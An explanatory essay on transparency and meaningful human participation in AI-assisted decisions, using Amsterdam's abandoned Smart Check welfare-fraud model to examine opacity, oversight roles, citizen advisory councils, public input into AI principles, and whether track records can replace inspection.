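# Transparency requirements for meaningful human participation in AI-assisted decisions

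## Who takes part in an AI-assisted decision, and what they cannot see

In an AI-assisted decision, an AI system supplies a score, recommendation or draft about a person or case, and a human has some part in the decision. Welfare offices, hospitals and employers make such decisions. Lawmakers tend to insist on human involvement. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) cites Ben Green's review of 41 policy documents, in which he found calls to limit fully automated decisions and preserve human discretion. So officials and clinicians check what systems recommend, auditors monitor how the systems perform, and the people the decisions are about may help design a system or object to the result. They all need information about the system to do this, but often have very little.

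Transparency is information about a system or a decision that a given person can obtain, understand and act on. A system is opaque to a person who cannot find out how it reaches its outputs, whatever the cause. The same document can make a system transparent to an engineer but leave it opaque to a benefit applicant who cannot use it.

### One application, from design to appeal

A city that pays welfare benefits wants to find incorrect applications before it pays out. This example is based on Smart Check, a tool that Amsterdam piloted in 2023 and then abandoned. Amsterdam developed its own model, but in the example a software company builds it because, according to *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025), public systems typically involve technology from private organisations.

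The company trains the model on the city's past investigations. Each case has a label for whether it deserved investigation, and the model learns which facts tended to go with which label. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by investigative journalists, describes the Amsterdam version, which computed a risk score from 15 features of the applicant and the application. Every application that scored above 0.56 went to further investigation.

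Suppose a woman applies after losing her job, and the model gives her application a score of 0.61. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, the official public description of Smart Check, sets out what would happen next. One enforcement employee checks whether the application really deserves an investigation. If it does, a second employee investigates and gives an opinion, and a third, from the income department, makes the decision. A flagged application is not automatically refused, but investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes, which Lighthouse Reports notes can be stressful or even traumatising. If the city refuses the benefit, the applicant can object and then go to court.

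Five kinds of participant appear in this story.

| Role | In the example | What the role involves | What they may not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected person | The applicant | Advise on the design, supply documents, object to a decision | That a model scored the application, and which facts raised the score |
| Reviewer | The employee who checks the flag | Accept or clear each flag | How often flags like this one turn out wrong |
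| Overseer | A manager in the city, or an outside auditor | Watch the system's errors as a whole; have it changed or stopped | What reviewers did with each flag, and why |
| Provider | The software company | Build, test and document the model | What happens to applicants after a flag |
| Deployer | The city | Decide to use the model, train the staff, answer for the decisions | How the company built and tested the model |

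Reviewers and overseers are easy to confuse because the word "oversight" covers both. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates real-time oversight, in which a person corrects single outputs before they do harm, from systemic oversight, in which people watch many outputs over days or weeks and retrain or redesign the system. It adds compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. Reviewers and overseers also see different information. If the model wrongly flags parents more often than other people, a reviewer cannot detect this from any single file. An overseer can see the pattern in the totals but may still not know whether a particular applicant was flagged correctly.

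The EU's AI Act also divides the work between the two organisations, according to the lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg's summary in *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 research seminar. The provider of a high-risk system must identify suitable oversight measures and either build them into the system or pass them to the deployer in the instructions for use. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. If the company doesn't tell the city about the system's weaknesses, the city can hardly train its reviewers on them.

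Murray-Rust and colleagues also include the data subjects, whose records the company used to train the model. A city could overlook this group. In the example, they are the people the city investigated years ago. They have not applied again, but how officials treated them then partly determines whom the model flags now.

### Why they cannot see it

In the 2016 paper *How the Machine "Thinks"*, Jenna Burrell traced opacity to three sources: deliberate secrecy, a lack of technical training, and the complexity of models that learn from data. The distinction matters because addressing one source does not address the others.

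Secrecy is a deliberate choice to withhold information. The company may treat the model as a trade secret, and the city may hide the 0.56 cut-off because it fears that applicants will adjust their answers to stay under it. The remedy is to disclose the information to the public or, where there is a good reason for confidentiality, to an auditor both sides trust.

Disclosure does not help an applicant who cannot understand what the city discloses, even if the city publishes every line of code. She needs either training, which is a lot to ask of someone who has just lost her job, or someone who can explain the material to her. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study of the public registers in which governments list their algorithms, suggests that people close to those affected may be well placed to explain it because of their experience and their skill as go-betweens.

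Complexity is a different kind of obstacle, since it can defeat the engineers themselves. A neural network may combine thousands of learned numbers in a way that nobody can restate as reasons. The possible remedies are technical: choose a simpler model, add tools that approximate an explanation, or give up on the inside and test the outputs. Amsterdam took the first course. Its model was an explainable boosting machine, which in its basic form adds up a separate contribution from each feature:

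log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*₁₅(*x*₁₅)

Here *p* is the risk score, *b* a fixed starting value, and each *f* a curve the model has learned for one feature, such as income. An engineer can read off how much each fact about the applicant raised or lowered her score. This addresses most of the complexity, but not secrecy or lack of technical training. If the city doesn't disclose these contributions, the explainable model is as opaque to the applicant as any neural network.

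The later *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) classifies opacity by who lacks knowledge of the system. Opacity is shallow when the people subject to a system do not know what it does but the institution could find out, standard when the analysts do not know either, and deep when the analysts could not possibly know. Müller builds on the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who calls a process opaque to a particular agent at a particular time if the agent does not then know everything relevant to it. Burrell's classification by cause is more useful for choosing a remedy, but Müller's shows more clearly who is to blame when people are not given an explanation. The benefit model in the example is a case of shallow opacity, so a city that told the applicant "the system has decided" could not claim that the technology prevents it from saying more.

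### Four things to be transparent about

Requests for "transparency" often don't specify what should be transparent. In the benefit example, it could be any of four things, and a person can know one of them thoroughly while knowing nothing about the other three.

Before any model exists, the city has to decide why it wants to select applications this way and which applications deserve investigation. Lighthouse Reports records that Amsterdam took its labels from past investigations and admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation. The city also had to choose what fair treatment would mean. It decided to even out the share of each group that the model would wrongly flag, but it could have picked another measure under which the same model would have looked unfair. These are political judgements, and residents don't need to know statistics to hold a view on who should bear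 the burden of mistaken investigations.

The model's features, learned curves, cut-off and test results mostly concern overseers and auditors, but the list of features is of interest to everyone. The Algorithm Register lists information on the home address, housing situation, earlier benefits, assets and income.

A single output is one score for one application. An explanation is an account of why the system gave that score, for instance that a recent change of address added more to the score of 0.61 than any other factor. The reviewer wants the explanation before deciding, and the applicant wants it afterwards.

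People most easily forget the record of what the humans and the AI each did. It would include the score, when the reviewer opened the file, whether she cleared or accepted the flag, what the investigator found, and who decided. In Amsterdam's procedure, staff could also refer an application for investigation when the model had not flagged it, so without a record, neither the applicant nor an auditor can tell whether a score or an official's hunch led to the investigation. The difference matters because an objection to one would not address the other.

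Murray-Rust and colleagues complain that most work on explaining AI is too narrow because it covers how models operate internally and leaves out the setting around them. The benefit example supports their complaint. Even a perfect explanation of the 0.61 would not tell the applicant why the city built the model or whether anyone looked at her file.

### From published information to usable information

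Many governments have responded to demands for transparency by publishing documents, but these can still be useless to everyone they concern. In *The Uses and Abuses of Transparency*, the accounting scholar David Heald (2022) distinguishes nominal from effective transparency. Nominal transparency is apparent compliance with laws and standards that fails to inform its audience because of obstacles to understanding. Effective transparency requires an audience that can access, understand and use the information. Both can increase together at first, but nominal transparency can then keep increasing while effective transparency falls. Heald calls the gap between them a transparency illusion. Publishing too much information can create this gap, and he warns that a government might deliberately overload readers to make a disclosure law ineffective.

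Algorithm registers show how this happens without bad intent. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's AI register, found that it gives affected people little insight into how officials make decisions, where discretion lies or how to challenge a harm. The study raises the concern that such disclosure shifts the work of holding government to account onto the public without giving them the means to do it. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* attributes part of the difficulty to a conflict between how much organisations are willing to disclose and what different publics need.

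Heald's test concerns the audience, while Murray-Rust and colleagues put more weight on what the audience can change. They call transparency meaningful when somebody can technically produce the information, it connects to the lived experience of the people concerned, and it helps make action possible. Privacy law, a supplier's commercial secrets, or a lack of city staff who can do the analysis can make the information impossible to produce. Whether it connects to lived experience depends on the people concerned. A freedom of information request is mostly useless to a single citizen, who finds both the procedure and the reply opaque, but an organised group can use one well.

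Acting on the information is the hard part. Murray-Rust and colleagues list several ways people can do so: using a legal mechanism that forces the organisation to change, damaging its reputation, going elsewhere, having a say in how the service treats their data, and helping to design it. A benefit applicant can apply to only one city, so she cannot go elsewhere, and on her own she is unlikely to do much damage to its reputation. She still has the right to correct her data, the right to object, and a seat in the design process if the city offers one. Telling her that her change of address raised her score explains why she is under investigation, but the information is meaningful only if she can show that the address on file is wrong and someone then has to review her case.

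People may need less understanding to act than this suggests. Murray-Rust and colleagues report Joel Walmsley's argument that people can contest decisions without fully understanding how they were made. That seems right but incomplete. An applicant who knows that she is entitled to the benefit can say so without having heard of boosting machines, but she still has to know that there was a decision, what it was based on, and where to send her objection.

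### What information cannot do alone

The same link between knowing and being able to act holds for the people on the city's side of the desk. Sterz and colleagues hold that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions are met, and their analysis applies to reviewers and overseers alike:

- *Epistemic access* is sufficient knowledge of the situation: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would bring about.
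- *Causal power* is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- *Self-control* is the ability to decide on any of the available courses of action and carry it through.
- *Fitting intentions* are intentions that suit the role, above all the intention to reduce risk.

Each of the four conditions can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting. The scheme has since become widely accepted in this field. The experts at the 2025 seminar adopted all four conditions, but this is weaker support than it looks because six of the seven people who had proposed them were present. The scheme is also a conceptual analysis, useful mainly because it identifies distinct ways a review can fail.

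Suppose the city gives its reviewer everything she could want to know about a flag: the contribution of each feature, the full file, and statistics on how often similar flags proved wrong. With enough time and expertise, she now has epistemic access, but she may still face problems that more information would not solve. The software may forward every flagged file to the investigators whatever she enters, which leaves her with what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. She may be able to clear flags but be too exhausted to concentrate after a long day of near-identical files. Or the city may judge her by the number of fraudulent applications caught, so that clearing a flag counts against her. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on workshops about oversight interfaces, concedes that designers may be unable to prevent poor oversight by people with conflicting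 interests, though more satisfying work might improve their motives.

The reviewer may be rested, conscientious and free to clear any flag, but she cannot tell which flags are wrong if her screen shows only a name and the words "worth investigating". If 40 of every 100 flags are wrong and she clears 50, she will on average clear 20 wrong flags and 30 right ones. That leaves 50 investigations, of which 20 are mistaken, the same 40 per cent error rate the city could expect if it cleared flags at random.

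Power may also affect how much people feel they know. In an experiment on overseeing a drone, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the drone's crash, than participants who had one. Although the experiment measured how knowledgeable participants felt and didn't test what they knew, the result gives a reason to doubt that a city can fix the information first and leave the question of authority until later.

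For Sterz and colleagues, a person is morally responsible for an outcome if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control, and a reviewer who lacks any of these is not responsible, even if her name is on the file. Gaube and colleagues regard this as the most serious failure of badly designed oversight, because it holds people responsible without giving them the agency to prevent harm and creates an illusion of human control. Whether a court would accept such a review as human involvement is a separate, legal question.

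Sterz and colleagues wrote for the people who oversee systems, but epistemic access and causal power apply to the applicant with little change. She too has to know what happened and be able to do something about it. Her power, however, depends on a reviewer, a city council or a judge who has to respond to what she says.

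## What affected people need to know to shape a system

People can influence a system most before it is built, when a city can still drop a variable or the whole plan. Amsterdam gave some residents a say at that stage in Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch), the real model behind the example of the benefit applicant. The city's account, on its research platform Openresearch.amsterdam, describes their role as crucial. A joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, republished by the Pulitzer Center as *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), is much harsher about the same events.

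### What the Participation Council saw

Amsterdam began designing the model in 2019, when caseworkers chose which applications to investigate and more than half of the investigations found nothing wrong. Officials wanted a model that would flag fewer people and be right more often. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), they cared less about catching fraudsters than about sparing people the debt of having to repay excess benefits.

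In late 2021 the project team took the plan to the Participation Council (*Participatieraad*), a body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives who advised the city on work and welfare. The Municipality of Amsterdam (2015) had adopted rules for the council that committed officials to informing it in time and in full. The team explained the model's purpose, the data and parameters it used, the bias analysis so far, and how caseworkers' work would change. Members asked questions, and two more meetings followed.

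In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It objected to variables such as year of birth because it considered age a discriminatory risk factor for fraud. It also thought it disproportionate to process so much personal data when only around 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. More broadly, it objected to the city running algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

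The city went ahead with the project. It removed age and other variables that might lead to discrimination, used fewer variables overall, and took more care to show that it handled personal data responsibly. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved the project.

### Which objections needed technical detail

Members only needed to know that year of birth was in the model to object to it, and a plain list of variables is enough for that. They didn't need to know how the model turned a birth year into part of a score, because they objected to counting age at all, however well it predicted anything.

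Checking whether the remedy worked takes much more than a list of variables. A model without age can still treat older and younger applicants differently if its other variables tend to vary with age, as assets and past benefits plausibly do. To find out, someone has to run the model and count the wrongly flagged people in each age group. Lighthouse Reports later got the city to produce such counts for applicants under 30, under 40 and under 50. With only a shortened list of variables, the council could tell that the city had listened, but not whether the change had helped the people the council was worried about.

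To make the argument about proportionality, a member had to know what the city was looking for, what personal data it would use and how rare the problem was, but nothing about the model. The council's figure of 3 per cent is roughly consistent with the city's other numbers. Caseworkers flagged around 7 per cent of people, and if more than half of investigations found nothing, investigators confirmed a problem for fewer than 3.5 per cent of people. This leaves out errors that nobody flagged, and an error is not necessarily fraud. A data scientist has no more authority than a benefit recipient to judge how much intrusion such a rate can justify.

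Other suggestions concerned the project's purpose. Anke van der Vliet, a council member who has campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s, wanted the city to concentrate on living costs that rise faster than benefits and on the requirement that recipients document every change in their circumstances. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but never apply. People can make such suggestions without model documentation. A detailed presentation of one model may even discourage these suggestions, because it invites comments on that model.

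### What the council could not have judged

The bias analysis that the council saw in 2021 can't have included the most important results, because the city's analysts didn't run the initial model until May 2022, two months after the council gave its advice. They ran it on applications received up to 28 March 2022. According to the Pulitzer Center article, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men. By then the council had stopped engaging with the project.

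The city also compared the model with its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before introducing a system. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. An affected person would want to know this, because stopping the model meant keeping the caseworkers. The comparison might not have changed the council's mind, since Van der Vliet told the journalists that the council had always called the existing process discriminatory. But the council could have used these figures to press the city to correct the caseworkers' bias too.

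The city did not test whether the model treated applicants with children differently. When Lighthouse did, it found that the model wrongly flagged full-time parents more often, and that the gap had widened after the team corrected the model for nationality. If the team had asked the council which groups to test before doing the analysis, someone with the background of Van der Vliet, who had helped found a group called Women on Welfare, could well have suggested parenthood without knowing any statistics.

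### Two accounts of the pilot

To correct the bias against migrants, the team gave some past cases more weight in training, and the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. In 2023 the city piloted the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Officials told the elected city council about the project only that March, shortly before the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, felt that officials were informing her and her colleagues and had no intention of asking for their views.

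| | The city | Lighthouse Reports and its partners |
|---|---|---|
| When the pilot ran | April to August 2023 | June to August 2023, by Lighthouse's dates |
| Finding applications that deserved investigation | Apparently better than the old method | No better than caseworkers |
| People wrongly flagged | Fewer | More applications flagged, with about the same share of them wrong |
| Bias | Inconclusive | Women 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged; Dutch nationals more likely than others |

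The city's and the journalists' accounts of wrongly flagged people are hard to reconcile. If a city investigates more applications and the share that deserve it hardly changes, more people are investigated needlessly. The journalists' account is better supported because it uses counts that the city produced from its own data and Lighthouse published, while the city's page gives no figures. However, Lighthouse never saw individual records, and it concedes that the city could not fully reproduce its own results when it re-ran parts of the analysis.

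It is also unclear what the pilot compared the model with. According to the joint article, a human reviewed each application alongside the model, but according to Lighthouse's methodology, the model fully replaced the old process. If so, any comparison with caseworkers has to use an earlier period. Lighthouse suspects that the cut-off for flagging was too low, which the city could easily have fixed, but a low cut-off doesn't explain why the bias changed direction.

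The two accounts are closer on bias than they look. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* calls the model biased and ineffective, while the city concluded only that it couldn't determine whether the model discriminated. The city's caution is defensible because, with so few applications and only some of them flagged, part of the difference between women and men could be chance. Its public description of the model is harder to defend, since the Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, still lists more equal treatment among the model's advantages and gives no pilot results.

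In early November 2023, de Zwart recommended ending the project. He argued that the model would unavoidably risk automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown enough need for it to justify that risk. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot later that month because he could not be certain of preventing discrimination. Some staff had wanted about another year of testing.

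The city council committee received the final evaluation the following February. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) gives the date as February 2023, which must be an error for 2024, because the pilot had not begun by February 2023 and the page dates from July 2024. On 17 April 2024 the city council agreed to end the project, which had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Caseworkers went back to selecting applications by the old method, whose bias the city had measured but not corrected.

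### A seat without a vote

The Participation Council got much of the information it needed and still could not stop the pilot. The usual tool for describing such a position is the ladder of citizen participation, which the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein published in a planning journal. Arnstein (1969) ranked eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens have over the result:

- Manipulation and therapy, at the bottom, only imitate participation.
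- Informing, consultation and placation are degrees of tokenism.
- Partnership, delegated power and citizen control, at the top, give citizens real power.

Arnstein's central claim is that "participation without redistribution of power is an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". In the extracts in Connection Newspapers' *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, she accepts consultation as a legitimate step but considers it a sham on its own, because it doesn't assure people that anyone will take their ideas into account. Placation gives citizens some influence, for instance through a few seats for handpicked members.

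The Participation Council belongs roughly at the placation rung of the ladder. It had a standing right to advise the city, even unasked, and the city acted on part of its advice. More information would not have moved the council higher. If the team had handed over all the code and every test result, the council could have written a better letter, but the same officials would have decided how to respond.

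In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane, Emanuel Moss and colleagues warned of "participation-washing", in which an organisation involves people in a system they have little power over, then uses their involvement to make the system look legitimate. They distinguish three kinds of participation: work, such as labelling data; consultation; and justice, which requires lasting relationships in which communities share power.

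The charge arguably applies to Amsterdam. The council opposed building Smart Check, and the city treated that opposition as advice on how to build it. In Openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, the city now presents the project as an example of valuable citizen input.

Even limited consultation can change a design, as it did here. The model used in the pilot no longer included age, and the city has openly acknowledged that the council wanted the project stopped. The consultation was therefore not empty, but this doesn't show that the council influenced the decision to end the project. Groot Wassink shared the council's concern about discrimination, but he acted 20 months after its advice, when he also had the pilot results and de Zwart's recommendation.

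It is unclear whether the advisory council should have had a veto. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts that it would have backed Smart Check, because its members were too afraid of another benefits scandal. A veto would also have let 15 unelected people block city policy, which raises a problem of democratic control. Amsterdam could have left the decision with elected politicians and still given the advice more weight by publishing its reasons for rejecting it, and by giving the city council both the advice and those reasons well before the pilot.

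Amsterdam's city council abolished the Participation Council on 24 January 2024. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Besluit van de raad van de gemeente Amsterdam tot intrekking* (2024) cites an evaluation that the system was not working properly and does not mention Smart Check. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) sets more specific rules on support for the council's successor. The city must supply adequate information in time, explain policy questions to members and expressly weigh any advice that arrives by the deadline. The successor can still only advise, and the ordinance doesn't require the city to give reasons when it rejects the advice. The ordinance also bars former members of the old council, to give other people a turn, so those who spent months on Smart Check can't bring that experience to the next model.

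People who join such a body need to know at the start what is still undecided. Amsterdam's guidelines tell officials to be clear from the outset about the scope of participation and what they will do with the input. Van der Vliet and her colleagues argued about whether the city should use the model at all, but only the choice of variables turned out to be negotiable. The guidelines also describe a citizen panel that has worked alongside the city's computer vision team since 2024, throughout the development of an image recognition system. A similar arrangement would have helped with the late test results, because the panel's members would still have been involved when the first bias figures arrived.

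### Why others cannot answer for them

Research by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development and the Toulouse School of Economics suggests that a city would misjudge what benefit recipients want if it tried to save time by asking the general public or having officials imagine the answer. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) summarises three surveys with more than 3,200 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants chose between a decision by a human administrator with a longer wait, for example eight weeks, and a faster decision by AI with a 5 to 30 per cent higher risk of wrongful rejection. About a fifth of the American sample were receiving benefits. In the British sample, the researchers aimed for equal numbers of people who did and did not receive Universal Credit, a benefit for low-income households.

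Many people accepted a small loss of accuracy in return for speed, but benefit recipients were much more reluctant. People who didn't receive benefits overestimated how far recipients would trust AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Recipients were better at judging the other group's view. Telling some participants that they could appeal to a human raised trust only slightly.

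The choices were simulated, so no one's income depended on them. In the scenarios, the AI made the decision, whereas Smart Check only selected applications for human investigation, so recipients might mind a tool like Smart Check less. We can learn little from a hypothetical appeal about how people would feel about an appeal process they had seen work. The finding about misjudgement is harder to dismiss, because officials also guess what other people think when they design a service without consulting its users.

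### How much transparency people ask for

*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026) describes six workshops at Geneva University Hospitals in which researchers asked clinicians, patients, caregivers, students and other staff how much they would need to know before accepting AI in medical care. Between 20 and 29 people attended each session. All 29 people who answered the opening questionnaire had used AI, but 13 had never come across the idea of AI transparency.

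Participants rated possible requirements as essential, useful or accessory. The right to request human review of an automated decision ranked above any information about the model, with 84 per cent calling it essential. The figure was 68 per cent each for an explanation of the determining factors, documentation of the training data and a statement of the model's confidence.

They then rated, on a scale from 1 to 10, the minimum transparency they would need in five situations. AI was increasingly involved in care across the five: it informed a patient through a public information tool, informed a clinician, decided who is seen first (triage), proposed a diagnosis and recommended a treatment. The average requirement rose from roughly 6.5 for the public information tool to above 7.7 for treatment, but perceived risk peaked at triage.

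The team repeated the ratings after a briefing of up to 20 minutes on methods for explaining AI and their limits. The average for each situation moved by at most 0.25 points. Bjelogrlic and colleagues took this to suggest that the requirements depend more on the medical stakes and the demand for human oversight than on technical knowledge. That fits the Participation Council's argument about proportionality, which didn't depend on technical knowledge either. But a briefing this short is a weak test, and a longer course might have changed what people asked for.

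In the last workshop, participants judged concrete proposals and became more selective. They accepted 79 of 151 without changes and rejected two, including one to record the use of AI in the prescription or care plan. They also had doubts about a right to human contact in the highest-stakes situations, because they weren't sure the hospital could provide it.

The sample is too small to generalise from. Only 27 people gave ratings after the briefing, all of them volunteers at one hospital, and only six of the 31 people first selected were patient, caregiver or parent representatives. The rise from 6.5 to 7.7 is also small compared with the disagreement between participants, whose ratings of a single requirement typically varied by two to four points. Bjelogrlic and colleagues recommend the method to other hospitals but do not claim that their figures generalise. The ratings also record only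 what participants said they wanted, and a patient who asks for transparency of 8 out of 10 may never open the document that the hospital writes for her.

### Public input into general-purpose models

A company that trains a general-purpose language model can ask the public about the written principles it trains the model to follow, even though it has no list of 15 variables to show people and its users are not a group with a council.

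In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write a constitution, a list of principles for an AI model to follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform where people vote on each other's short statements and add their own. The researchers took the statements with broad support, merged similar ones and reworded them as principles. They then trained one model on this public list and another on Anthropic's own. In this training method, a model judges possible answers against the principles, and those judgements shape its later behaviour. The two lists overlapped by about half. The model trained on the public list showed less bias than the other across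 nine social categories and did about as well in language and mathematics.

A participant could check the final list for her own statement. It was much harder to find out whether the statement had changed the model's behaviour, because that required comparing the two models, and the researchers designed and ran the comparison. The experiment also had a limited effect on the product people used. According to the model card for Claude 3, which Anthropic released in 2024, the project contributed one additional principle, which encouraged respect for disability rights.

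For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank alternative model answers to questions on which people's values differ, and to explain their rankings. It compared the results with its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, and drafted changes where the two conflicted. It adopted some of these changes and postponed or declined others. Ranking answers requires no technical knowledge, and anyone can compare the old wording of the Model Spec with the new.

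Both projects are consultation on Arnstein's ladder, since the companies decided what to ask and what to adopt. They also leave participants with less to check than Amsterdam did. Someone with the versions of Smart Check that the city disclosed can confirm that age is no longer among the variables, but a new sentence in the Model Spec shows only that OpenAI changed the document. To see whether the model's behaviour changed, participants would have to test it before and after the revision on the questions they had disagreed about. They would have to ask each question several times, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time.

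## Judging a system by its track record

A system's track record consists of statistics on how its past outputs compared with the truth or with later outcomes. People can learn something about a system this way without looking inside it, for example by putting the same question to a model many times and counting the good answers. Some philosophers think that a good enough track record makes inspection unnecessary. If they are right, a city could meet most demands for transparency by publishing the error rates of its AI systems.

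### The case against inspection

People who favour judging a system by its track record often take their examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it works, and researchers are still uncertain how lithium steadies patients' moods. But plausible explanations have sometimes led to harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because a theory of the disease implied that removing more tissue would prevent more recurrences. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false.

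The argument from such cases to AI has four premises:

1. People may rely on a drug, an instrument or an expert whose workings they can't follow, provided they have good evidence that it is usually right.
2. Testing a system's outputs against known answers can supply that evidence.
3. Looking inside the system adds little to it.
4. Insisting on a model that people can inspect often means accepting a less accurate one, and patients pay for the extra mistakes.

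If all four hold, nobody should demand to see inside a system that has passed its tests.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a version of this argument that they call computational reliabilism. In their example, a black box calculates chemotherapy doses, and staff are justified in trusting a particular dose because the system gets doses right most of the time, even if nobody can trace the calculation. Four kinds of evidence can show that a system is usually right: checks against known solutions and experimental data, tests of whether a result is an artefact of the model, a history of successful and failed use, and expert judgement.

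They support the third premise with a regress argument. Suppose a hospital adds a second program to a skin cancer classifier to colour in the parts of each image that supposedly mattered. The doctor still needs a reason to believe that the colouring matches what the classifier did, and the second program may be just as opaque. This is a good argument against add-on explanations, but it has much less force against a model like Amsterdam's, where the explanation is the calculation itself because the contributions of the 15 features add up to the score.

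Durán and Jongsma also waver on how much they claim. They present their theory as not requiring transparency, but later call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a black box is reliable. In their *Response to our reviewers*, they say their commentators' most prominent worry was how well the theory serves as an alternative to transparency.

The fourth premise holds only where accuracy and readability conflict. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) points out that for some medical problems, a relatively simple model can be about as accurate as a complex one. In those cases, patients lose little or nothing if the hospital chooses the model that people can read.

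Even if every premise holds, the conclusion is only about what to believe, and Durán and Jongsma accept that a doctor needs more than this before acting. In their example, a reliable system predicts a dangerous infection in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both believe the prediction and are trying to keep the baby safe, and no accuracy figure can show which of them is right. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that if AI surpasses doctors in accuracy and reliability, doctors will have a prima facie duty to align their verdicts with it. The baby's case suggests that this duty could apply to accepting the prediction but not to choosing the treatment.

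### Are people any more transparent?

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) suspect that critics hold algorithms to a standard that no human decision-maker meets. They quote a researcher who thinks a human credit checker is more likely to approve a loan for a well-dressed applicant than for an unshaven one. The credit checker would give other reasons, and might sincerely believe them. Judges explain their rulings in writing, but appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible. A research review also found that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors in similar ways.

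People may be especially uneasy about algorithms because they wrongly believe that they know how other humans reach decisions. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, attributes this explanation to Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues.

Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanations but object to the demand to see a model's internals. They find that demand in a 2018 report by a House of Lords committee, which wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent AI in some fields even at the expense of accuracy. Zerilli and colleagues would rather have an algorithm's users give the kind of reasons that a person gives, such as how much weight each factor carried. They agree only partly with the reliabilists, because they ask for reasons as well as results.

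*Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, by Hill, reduces the double standard argument to two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and the second is that, if so, it is a mistake to demand more transparency from AI. Hill rejects the second premise because human minds evolved slowly in similar environments, so their hidden processes are fairly stable and uniform, whereas AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and serve different goals. While people "will continue to be racist in predictable ways", AI systems may therefore discriminate in new ways.

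Hill is right that familiarity matters, but even familiar faults can go unmeasured. Amsterdam learned the direction of its caseworkers' bias only by comparing them with a model. A reliabilist could also accept everything Hill says about novelty and conclude that AI needs more testing, not inspection. The disagreement would then be about whether testers can think of the right tests. Inspecting a model may reveal errors that testing misses because nobody thought to look for them.

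Zerilli and colleagues also consider whether algorithms deserve stricter treatment because each one affects so many people. They answer that human decisions can also affect many people, as when a supreme court's rulings bind a whole country, and that the standard should depend on the stakes, whoever decides. This seems right, but it overlooks the loss of alternatives. If one prejudiced lender turns an applicant away, the applicant can try another, but that doesn't help if all the lenders use the same model.

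### What outside testing can establish

For high-stakes decisions, Zerilli and colleagues want both humans and machines to undergo regular checks of their actual performance, in addition to initial certification. How much these checks can prove depends on the number of cases.

Suppose an auditor checks *n* randomly chosen cases and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean cases in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. She wants to know how high *p* could be before a clean run became implausible, with a chance of only 5 per cent:

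(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 300 clean cases, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is no higher than about 1 per cent. In a city with 20,000 applications a year, that could still mean 200 errors. To lower the limit to 0.1 per cent, she needs 3,000 clean cases. One error among the original 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

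The limit also applies only to applicants as a whole. If just 30 of the 300 were single parents, the absence of errors is still consistent with an error rate of almost 10 per cent among single parents.

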